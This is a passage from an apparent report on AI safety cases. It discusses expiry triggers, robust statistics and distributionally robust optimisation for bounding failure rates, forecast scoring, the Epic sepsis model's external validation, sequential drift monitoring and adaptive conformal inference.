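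Outsiders may find it hard to check the assumed rate of change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and this speed-up could shorten the doubling time further. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of this research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore have to take the estimate largely on trust. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

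Readers cannot learn from a publication deadline which events would overturn the conclusion sooner. Stelling and colleagues want companies to link a measurable sign of risk to a required strength of safeguards, and to stop development or deployment if they cannot reach that strength. But all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Nobody can say when a condition worded that way has been met, so two people could read the same test result and disagree about whether the safety case still holds.

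The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to include safety margins that allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. Their report on each model must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Companies still choose the size of the margin, however. At 3.6 months per doubling, a six-month interval between updates would use up 1.7 doublings of that margin before anyone had measured or corrected anything.

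### Dates, triggers and automatic updates

An expiry date is easy to enforce because nobody has to measure anything to know that it has passed. But the developer has to assume a rate of change in advance, and the 14-month case in the earlier example stayed in force seven months too long. A shorter period reduces this danger but takes more work. If every report took six months to write, a developer could not renew a three-month case before it ran out.

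A measured trigger can end a case early when progress is faster than predicted, but only if someone can take the measurement. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results saying that measurements above 16 hours were "unreliable with our current task suite". A safety case set to lapse at 20 hours would then have depended on a test that could not reliably detect when a model reached that level. METR also says it cannot promise to cover every notable model, and at one point that year its list of models without a result included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The developer can guard against both problems by writing the case so that it also lapses when the measurement is missing or out of range.

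Other triggers fail because nobody knew the condition mattered. While preparing the Opus 4 report, Anthropic's staff found that two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were studying depended on a file-permissions problem that no one had been tracking.

In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers would revise throughout a system's life with partly automated tools. The idea came from work on automated vehicles. Software links claims in the case to indicators measured during operation. When an indicator or the system changes, the software shows which claims need attention, so people don't have to search a long document.

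But software can update only the parts of a case that someone has connected to data. Suppose the chatbot developer's case draws its failure rate from a weekly sample, but the statement that questions about medicines make up 1% of use was typed in by hand. After the pharmacy chain arrives, the program will keep issuing a new version every week with the old 1% in it, and the recent date on the cover may make reviewers less likely to check. Much of the work on the Opus 4 report consisted of asking people about who would notice a strange action by the model, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. Those answers can change when a team reorganises or an engineer leaves, so someone has to ask again.

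## Using robust statistics to allow for a wrong forecast

A developer who renews every forecast on schedule will still get some of them wrong. Most of the arguments described so far estimate the risk by assuming the forecast is right. Robust statistics, a field that began in the 1960s, can be used to estimate how high the risk could be if the forecast is wrong by at most a stated amount. This estimate is higher, but it holds in more of the futures that might occur.

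### One bad value in six

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of a partly wrong assumption in 1964. In the form given by *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), the data come from a mixture

F = (1 − ε) · Φ + ε · H,

where Φ is the normal distribution that the statistician assumed, H is an unknown distribution, and ε is the contaminated share.

Suppose six operators take 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 seconds to respond to an alarm. The mean and the median are both 4 seconds. If someone records the 6-second time as 600 seconds, the mean rises to 103 seconds, while the median stays at 4.

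Statisticians have two classical measures of this difference, and *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) defines both. The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination. Mix a share ε of values at a point x into the distribution F, recalculate the statistic T, and divide the change by ε:

influence of x = [T(mixture) − T(F)] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero.

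The influence of a value x on the mean is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. For the median of a smooth distribution, the influence depends only on whether x lies above or below the median, so a value of 600 has no more influence than a value of 7.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move the statistic as far as they liked. It is one value in six for the mean of the six times and three in six for the median. If an estimator of a distribution's centre shifts by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally, its breakdown point cannot be above one half.

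Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, consider this measure too pessimistic because people usually care about errors much smaller than infinity. They instead measure the smallest share of the data that must change to move the result by a chosen amount. Moving the median of the six times by at least one second requires changing two values. For example, replacing the 2 and the 3 with very large numbers raises the median to 5.5. Moving the mean by one second requires changing only one value, such as the 6 to a 12.

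But the median is a poor guide if the 600 seconds were real. An operator who left the desk for ten minutes may be the one who fails to prevent an accident. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to when the error happens. Classical robust statistics deals with errors that entered the data before the decision, so the statistician tries to undo them. A deployment forecast goes wrong after the decision, so the developer has to prepare for the worst that could follow.

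### When 1% of cases may be anything

Huber's model can describe future use as well as past data, with ε as the share of requests that may be of any kind. The developer has to assume that the system fails on all of these requests, as with requests missing from a forecast. If ε is 1%, the developer cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1%, however much they test the system on the familiar 99%.

The developer can get a better bound by limiting what the system can do in unfamiliar cases. Suppose a shop's AI agent may refund up to $5,000 without approval. If 1% of requests could be anything, they could cost the shop up to $50 per request, averaged over all requests. A cap of $100 reduces that to $1. The shop doesn't have to predict what customers will ask for, as long as its payment software enforces the cap. A filter meant to recognise unfamiliar requests provides less assurance, because the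 developer has to predict that it will recognise them.

Alternatively, the system could act only when it has good evidence that it will be right. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested this on medical and mathematics questions, in 16 settings where the researchers arranged the order of the questions to defeat such methods. A model that answered every question exceeded its permitted error rate in all 16 settings. The selective method never exceeded that rate, but it answered no questions in nine of the settings.

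### The worst case within a radius

Contamination allows a small part of future use to be anything. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead limits how far future use as a whole may differ from the test. The developer chooses an ambiguity set, the collection of possible environments over which a robust guarantee must hold. Blanchet and colleagues write that most researchers use a ball, which contains every distribution whose distance from the tested one is at most a radius r. Then

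worst-case risk = highest average loss under any distribution Q in the set.

Someone training a system looks for the version with the lowest worst-case risk. Someone evaluating a finished system only has to calculate the figure. (The guardrail that goes by the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis follows the same principle.)

A common choice of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers in detail:

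D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x) / P(x)).

It is zero when Q and P are the same, and large when cases that were rare in P are common in Q. Blanchet and colleagues suggest imagining an adversary who can change the weights of the tested cases within a fixed budget. To do the most damage, the adversary would multiply the weights of all failing cases by one factor and reduce all the others by another. The worst failure rate q is therefore the higher solution of

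q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r.

Suppose the tested rate p is one in 10,000. If q is 37.6 in 10,000, the two terms are about 0.0137 and −0.0037, which add up to 0.01. So a radius of 0.01 allows the failure rate to rise to about 38 in 10,000. If q is one in 1,000, the terms are about 0.0023 and −0.0009, so a radius of 0.0014 allows a tenfold rise.

Ordinary changes in use can be much larger than that. When the pharmacy chain raised the share of questions about combining medicines from 1% to 10%, the divergence was

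0.1 · ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.144,

or about 100 times the radius of 0.0014.

The usual ways of setting a radius give no protection against such changes. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) explains that one common radius is based on the random error in a sample. For n tests, 2n times the divergence between the sample and its source approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With 100,000 tests and two possible outcomes, the radius for 95% confidence is 3.84/200,000, or about 0.00002. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink towards zero as the sample grows. DRO then protects against overfitting (learning the accidents of a particular sample) but not against a change in the environment. Reviewers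 of a result described as "distributionally robust" should therefore ask how the developer set the radius.

Like the ratio limit, a Kullback-Leibler ball does not cover cases that were absent from the test, however large its radius. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that such a ball around a finite sample therefore can never contain a continuous true distribution. The paper instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball can include new cases that are close to tested ones, but someone has to define "close". Questions about 10 and 100 milligrams of a drug differ by one character, but an answer that is safe for one could be deadly for the other.

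### The smallest error that changes the conclusion

A developer can also report the figure of 0.0014 without choosing a radius at all. It is the smallest forecast error that would overturn the claim that fewer than one request in 1,000 will fail, and readers can judge for themselves whether an error of that size is plausible. Other measures of forecast error give equivalent figures:

| Kind of forecast error | Smallest error that raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
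|---|---|
| Unforeseen requests, on all of which the system fails | 0.09% of use |
| Failing cases become more common | Ten times as common |
| Any reweighting of tested cases | Divergence of 0.0014 |

The 0.09% is also the threshold breakdown point of the test record. With ten recorded failures in 100,000 conversations, the conclusion would be wrong if the judge had missed another 90.

Medical researchers use a similar report for studies that did not assign treatments at random. Two patients may look alike in the records but differ in some hidden way that made one more likely to receive the treatment. In the sensitivity analysis that Paul Rosenbaum developed in the 1980s, the researcher assumes that hidden differences can multiply the odds of treatment by at most a factor Γ, works out the least favourable result, and then raises Γ until the conclusion no longer holds. A finding that fails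 at a Γ of 1.1 is fragile, but one that still holds at a Γ of 5 is hard to attribute to hidden differences.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, describe their measure as a version of sensitivity analysis for changes in distribution. It is

s = exp(−D),

where D is the smallest divergence that would bring the quantity of interest to zero. For a safety claim, that quantity can be the failure rate minus the permitted limit. An s-value near 0 means that only a very large shift could change the conclusion, and a value near 1 means that a tiny one could. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, although they say that any threshold should depend on how much shift people expect.

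They illustrate the measure with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that produce almost the same fitted line. The slope is 0.5 in all four, with a p-value of 0.002, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. In the data set with an s-value of 0.63, the points lie on a curve, so the slope could fall to zero if different x-values became common. The p-values don't reflect this because they measure only sampling error.

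For rare failures, an s-value that allows every kind of shift is nearly useless. In the example above it is 0.9986. If the tested failure rate were one in a billion, one-millionth of the limit, the s-value would still be 0.987. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) argues that a very small shift can usually reverse a conclusion if analysts allow any kind of shift, so they need to restrict the kinds they consider.

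Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore also define s-values for a shift in one chosen variable, with the distribution of everything else given that variable staying the same. In the pharmacy example, the tested failure rate was one in 100,000. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000. An unrestricted shift could reach it with a divergence of 0.00014. If only the mix of topics can change, questions about combining medicines would have to rise to 10% of use, which is a divergence of 0.144, about 1,000 times larger. No mix of topics could reach a limit of one in 500, because the chatbot fails on only one in 1,000 questions even in its worst topic, so the s-value for topics would be 0.

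The developer can state this result without mentioning divergence by saying that the failure rate stays within the limit until questions about combining medicines exceed 10% of use. An operator can monitor that share. But the statement is true only while the chatbot's failure rate on those questions stays at one in 1,000.

### Robust methods under real shifts

That last condition often fails in real data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, separated changes in the mix of inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They trained more than 86,000 model configurations on census and traffic data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of data sets, and in over 80% of those pairs the main cause was a change in the relation between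 inputs and outcomes.

A model built to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 was right 81.7% of the time in California but only 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues gave the model one more variable, how well each person speaks English, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The distributionally robust optimization (DRO) methods in the study were sensitive to their settings and varied widely in performance, and Liu and colleagues recommend giving more weight to remedies such as collecting better data.

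They think these changes are so common in tabular data because important variables are missing, and they expect fewer in image and language tasks, where the input usually contains what someone needs to judge the answer. This may not hold for AI agents. For instance, a request to delete a folder may not mention the other programs that read from it.

Later experiments have also found that standard training is hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) collects such findings from 2021 onwards, in which researchers simply pooled the data from all available sources and tuned an ordinary model carefully. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks that required a model to work in an unfamiliar setting, with combinations of video, sound, text and vibration data. They compared standard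 training with eight specialised methods, and with a model trained on data from the new setting:

| Task | Standard training | Best specialised method | Trained on the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Judging sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, so a developer could not have known in advance which to choose. Most of these methods try to learn features that stay the same across settings instead of minimising a worst-case risk, so the results are only indirect evidence about DRO.

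DRO has done better where researchers could describe the expected shift more narrowly. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) considers only changes in group proportions. Average accuracy can hide the harm these changes do. In one simulation, where two of the four groups made up 90% of the training data, the model's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% in the worst one.

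The method estimates the groups by clustering the training data, and its ambiguity set contains every possible mixture of them. It then adjusts a small part of a pretrained model to reduce the loss in the worst mixture. On average across five public data sets, accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and accuracy averaged over all groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. Adjusting the same part of the model with an ordinary objective left worst-group accuracy at 47.3%, so the gain came from the robust objective, not the extra training.

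The gains were smaller when the model moved between US states, where other things besides the group proportions can change. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.3% on average, or to 71.9% with a different ambiguity set. When the model moved from Massachusetts to Michigan, worst-group accuracy fell with both sets, from 71.9% to 66.4% and 70.5%.

There is less evidence for language models. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, searched for prompts that would work well across all distributions within a fixed divergence of the evaluation data. On a debugging task, this improved performance under distribution shift by about 25 percentage points.

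None of these experiments achieved a failure rate close to what a safety case needs. An accuracy of 72.6% in the worst group means an error in more than one case in four. The experiments show that a robust objective can reduce common errors when its ambiguity set suits the shift, but they provide no evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 requests.

### Is the radius just another forecast?

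One objection is that a developer who can't predict how people will use a system can't predict how wrong the forecast will be either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) acknowledges that the extent of a shift is generally unknown and that many researchers choose the radius by rule of thumb or arbitrarily. Li and colleagues add that reliable learning is generally impossible if the shift may be of any kind and nothing is known about it.

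The objection is correct, but the radius is a looser forecast than the one it replaces. If medicines turn out to make up 2% of questions, a developer who predicted exactly 1% is wrong, while one who predicted at most 10% is right. The looser forecast is true whenever the exact one is, so it is at least as likely to hold.

The price is extra caution, and Li and colleagues derive a bound that includes it:

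extra loss in use ≤ L · (distance from actual use to the nearest distribution in the set) + cost of caution + other terms.

L limits how quickly the loss can change from one case to a similar one. A larger radius reduces the distance, which becomes zero once the set contains actual use, but increases the performance lost to caution. The other terms do not depend on the radius.

Li and colleagues find that DRO is the better choice when the size of a shift is known but its direction is not. When the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated, a method called robust satisficing can do better. It has no radius. Instead, the developer chooses an acceptable baseline loss, and the method looks for the decision with the smallest k for which

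loss under Q ≤ baseline + k · (distance from Q to the tested distribution)

holds for every Q. In a simulated stock-planning problem, robust satisficing cost less than DRO when ordering in advance was cheap and demand rose much more than the planners expected. When advance orders were expensive and the planners had overestimated the rise, DRO cost less.

Past data can sometimes support a choice of radius. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined 680 replication studies in the social sciences, which tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They used the result at one site to predict the result at another. Prediction intervals that ignored differences between sites missed the true result too often, and correcting for participants' age, gender and similar characteristics did not solve the problem. Intervals based on the worst case were reliable but too wide. On a standard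 scale, the hidden differences between sites were often no larger than the visible ones. Intervals that used the visible differences as a limit on the hidden ones were reliable and much narrower.

Jin and colleagues limit this finding to settings like careful replications, where sites differ in many small, accidental ways. They do not expect it to hold if, for example, one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. The arrival of a pharmacy chain is that kind of change, and attackers introduce differences deliberately.

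*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* sets the radius by simulating a shift within the training data. The researchers rank the training examples in each group along a single scale, hold out the top and bottom fifths in turn, and choose the radius that gives the best accuracy for minority groups in the held-out data. This works only if the shift at deployment is about as large as the differences within the training data.

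The shape of the set matters as much as its size. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends building it from the changes that people expect in the task at hand, not from an abstract ball. In the pharmacy example, a ball with a radius of 0.144 around the tested rate of one in 100,000 allows a failure rate of about 2.2%, more than 200 times the rate that the pharmacy's arrival caused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against underestimating the risk, since a change confined to rare but consequential cases can be dangerous even if average performance stays stable.

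The chatbot's developer could instead set a separate limit for each kind of change. Suppose questions about combining medicines make up at most 10% of use, and the failure rate on them at most doubles to two in 1,000. Suppose also that other familiar questions still cause no failures, and that at most 0.01% of use is unforeseen. The worst failure rate is then about three in 10,000, counting every unforeseen request as a failure. Someone who knows the pharmacy business can dispute the 10% without knowing any statistics. A third of the total comes from the unforeseen requests, and the developer can reduce the harm from those by restricting what the chatbot can do.

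## Testing the forecast separately from the system

Anyone with the usage records can check a forecast that questions about combining medicines will stay below 10% of use, without testing the chatbot. A developer can therefore keep a record of such forecasts and score them, as weather services do with forecasts of rain. A good record doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be right, but a developer with a poor record, or none, has little reason to expect that it will be.

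### Freezing and scoring a forecast

The developer has to write down the quantity being forecast, the period, the measuring procedure and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome, and then not change them. Someone who can adjust these afterwards can make almost any forecast look good. OpenAI tried to follow this procedure with its predictions for ChatGPT.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score, for example, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

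q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q.

The absolute difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y is not a proper score. If the true probability of failure is q, the expected score is q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half. A developer scored this way would then do best to forecast that failures never happen.

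The Brier score barely penalizes a forecast of zero failures when failures are rare. If one request in 1,000 fails, a developer who forecasts zero has an expected penalty only 0.000001 higher than one who forecasts the right rate. The logarithmic score is also proper but stricter. It is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty at the first failure.

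A score means little without a comparison, and the usual one is a naive rule such as "no change". The skill of a forecast is

1 − (penalty of the forecast / penalty of the naive rule).

Suppose medicines made up 1% of questions last year, the developer forecasts 2% for this year, and the actual figure is 3%. With squared error, the penalty is 1 for the developer and 4 for the naive rule, which forecasts 1% again, so the developer's skill is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. One success could be luck. Twenty forecasts for the same year are also weaker evidence than they seem, because one surprise, such as a new business customer, can make many of them wrong at once.

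A developer with no track record of forecasts can test its forecasting method on old data. In out-of-time testing, the forecaster uses only data from before a certain date to predict what came after it. A random split would make the test too easy, because conversations from the same week would land in both parts. People who already know what happened may still choose a method that would have predicted it, so the developer should set aside the most recent period and test on it only once.

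External validation goes further by having people who did not build the model test it in a place where its builders did not collect data. Medicine has long experience with this, including one well-known case with disappointing results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

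Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

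The new hospital only partly explained the model's lower accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. A larger sample would not have fixed either problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

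Epic released a second version in 2022, and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems:

| Health system | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
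| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's forecast was about right, and slightly pessimistic for two of the four. The original version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, and a hospital also has to choose a threshold for alerts. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

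Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the results don't show how the unadjusted version would perform. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. The model's alerts may also have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which is some evidence that the alerts did not have a large effect of this kind.

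In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

An external validation can go out of date like any other test, so the developer has to keep comparing the forecast with what happens. If the developer runs an ordinary statistical test every day and investigates whenever the result is significant, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test, because a 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single test. When Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a standard test at the 5% level with each new observation, it raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

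A betting game shows how a test can let people check the results as often as they like. Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot fails in at most ten of every 100,000 conversations. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the claim. Each failure doubles her money, and each conversation without one costs her about 0.01% of it. If the rate is exactly ten in 100,000, the bets are fair and she can't expect to gain. After 100,000 conversations, she has about five cents if ten failed and about $48 if 20 did.

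A gambler whose bets are all fair or unfavourable has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying their starting money by c (Ville's inequality, 1939). The developer can therefore check the sceptic's money after every conversation and raise an alarm when it reaches $20. If the claim is true, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use related mathematics to detect a rise in risk:

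1. Calculate an upper confidence bound U on the error rate from tests before release.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest rise that is acceptable.
3. After each new case whose correct answer is known, calculate a lower confidence bound L on the average error rate since release. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously.
4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the average error rate never exceeds the original rate by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The cases must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing.

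This method ignores harmless changes, which people can't always recognise by eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Moving the digits looked like the mildest change to a person, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the network's accuracy.

Conformal test martingales, another betting method, test whether new cases still resemble the old ones. Each new case gets a p-value, the share of cases at least as strange as it is. If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A sceptic who expects strange cases can place a bet on each one that multiplies her money by 1 + (0.5 − p), which is fair if nothing has changed. If she starts with $1 and nine cases in a row have a p-value of 0.1, each multiplies her money by 1.4 and she ends with more than $20. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes retraining a model when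 the money passes such a threshold.

This test can also raise an alarm after a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore reweights the old cases to match mild changes in the inputs, so that the alarm goes off only when reweighting can't handle the change. In its example, which uses simulated sepsis data, the method adapts if a hospital starts to see more young adults, for whom the model already predicts well. It raises an alarm if patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill. In the microbe case, a second monitor that checks only the inputs raises no alarm, so the hospital can tell that the relation between age and illness has changed.

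### What the alarms miss

A test of the average error rate since release reacts slowly after a long good record. Suppose 1% of the first 10,000 answers are wrong, the limit is 2%, and the error rate then jumps to 5%. The average won't pass 2% until the system has given another 3,333 answers. The sceptic in the betting game has the same problem, because she may have only a few cents left to bet with when the error rate jumps. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. But such a procedure will eventually raise a false alarm, and the theory guarantees only a minimum average wait before it does. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring language models as the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

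The tests of error rates also need correct answers, which usually means paying people to judge cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this cost by having an AI model label most cases and using a few human labels to estimate and remove the AI model's bias, so the limit on false alarms holds however poor the AI labels are. In one experiment, they monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its true average error passed the acceptable level at step 280. A test with only human labels raised an alarm around step 530, and the new method did so around step 500. With a stronger AI model as the labeller, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. Even this is a long delay, and by default the experiments accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm.

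An alarm can also come from a change in the judge, the AI model that many companies use to score another model's answers. The judge's supplier may update it without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of examples that humans have also scored. A change in the product can't affect these examples, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge has changed. In 60 runs with a real version change, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the product. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also disturbed the main monitor, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

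Developers also replace the monitored model itself. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), earlier tests of this kind were valid only for one fixed model. For question-answering systems, the paper proposes a test that limits false alarms over the whole deployment, even when the model is replaced.

### Adaptive conformal inference

People must decide how to respond to an alarm, whereas adaptive conformal inference corrects a forecast automatically after each outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for data that are not exchangeable.

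Take the electricity company that wants its predicted range to miss the true demand on at most 10% of days. Each day it issues the range that ordinary conformal prediction would give for a miss rate of αₜ. It then updates this working rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target of 0.1, errₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005. A miss then lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a day without a miss raises the rate by 0.0005.

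If the working rate falls below 0, the method issues an unlimited range, which can't miss. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and has to miss. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since every miss and every success moves it by a fixed amount, the number of misses can't stray far from the target either. After T days,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

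where α₁ is the starting value. This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. With a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the miss rate could still be 28% after 1,000 days but at most 11.8% after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how much share prices would move each day. During the 2008 financial crisis, the ordinary method's coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well below 90%. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, varied no more than chance would explain.

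But a forecast can meet its target on a two-year average and still miss often in a single month. Missing 100 days in 1,000 meets the 10% target exactly, even if the misses come during heatwaves, when a wrong forecast could cause a blackout. If the method starts from a working rate of 0.1, the company's range could miss 23 days in a row before the method had to issue an unlimited one. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a useless forecast can also meet a long-run target. For example, a company could meet the 10% target by issuing an unlimited range on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth.

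Insisting on a very accurate average can make the daily forecasts worse. Even a perfect forecaster with a 10% miss rate will typically have about 30 more or fewer than 1,000 misses over 10,000 days, purely by luck. A method that must stay closer to 1,000 than that has to compensate for luck by making some ranges too wide or too narrow. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that if the permitted error in the average shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can satisfy it and still do as well as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are stable. If the permitted error has to shrink faster, as it does with the bound of 181/T, the daily forecasts must get worse.

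Late feedback makes long runs of misses more likely. If the company forecasts ten days ahead, it learns of each miss ten days later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that the method then behaves like ten separate sequences, each updated every tenth day. In the worst case, each sequence misses 23 times in a row, which makes 230 consecutive days of misses.

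Newer versions of online conformal inference react faster to distribution shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds that apply to shorter periods and don't require knowing the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also corrects past predictions, and in simulations its coverage stayed close to the target after a sudden change, while other methods performed worse. All these methods adjust based on observed outcomes, so none can prevent the first miss.

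### The car on a slippery patch

Some monitors rely on a model's confidence in its own predictions instead of waiting for outcomes. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests this idea on robots with learned world models. Each robot had a safety filter, a program that overrides a planned action if the world model predicts that the action will lead to trouble. If the world model is wrong, the filter may fail to override a dangerous action.

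Cao and Bansal compared several ways of detecting such errors. One filter measured the disagreement among an ensemble, a group of networks that all make the same prediction. Another checked whether its safety estimates were consistent from one step to the next. Their own filter compared each prediction with the state that the robot inferred from its next camera image. It then used adaptive conformal inference to set a margin based on recent errors, and evaluated each action by the worst state within that margin.

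In one simulation, a car had learned its world model from 1,500 trips without any slippery ground. The researchers then added a slippery patch on which it moved 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the patch, the ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, because the networks all made similar wrong predictions, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The consistency score stayed at zero for several steps because the safety estimates came from the same mistaken model. But the observed prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch, and the filter that used it steered the car away in time.

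In the next simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. When the researchers disturbed the model's timing or delayed its observations, their filter had the most successes. The ensemble filter had the fewest failures in those tests, but it often stopped the arm from finishing.

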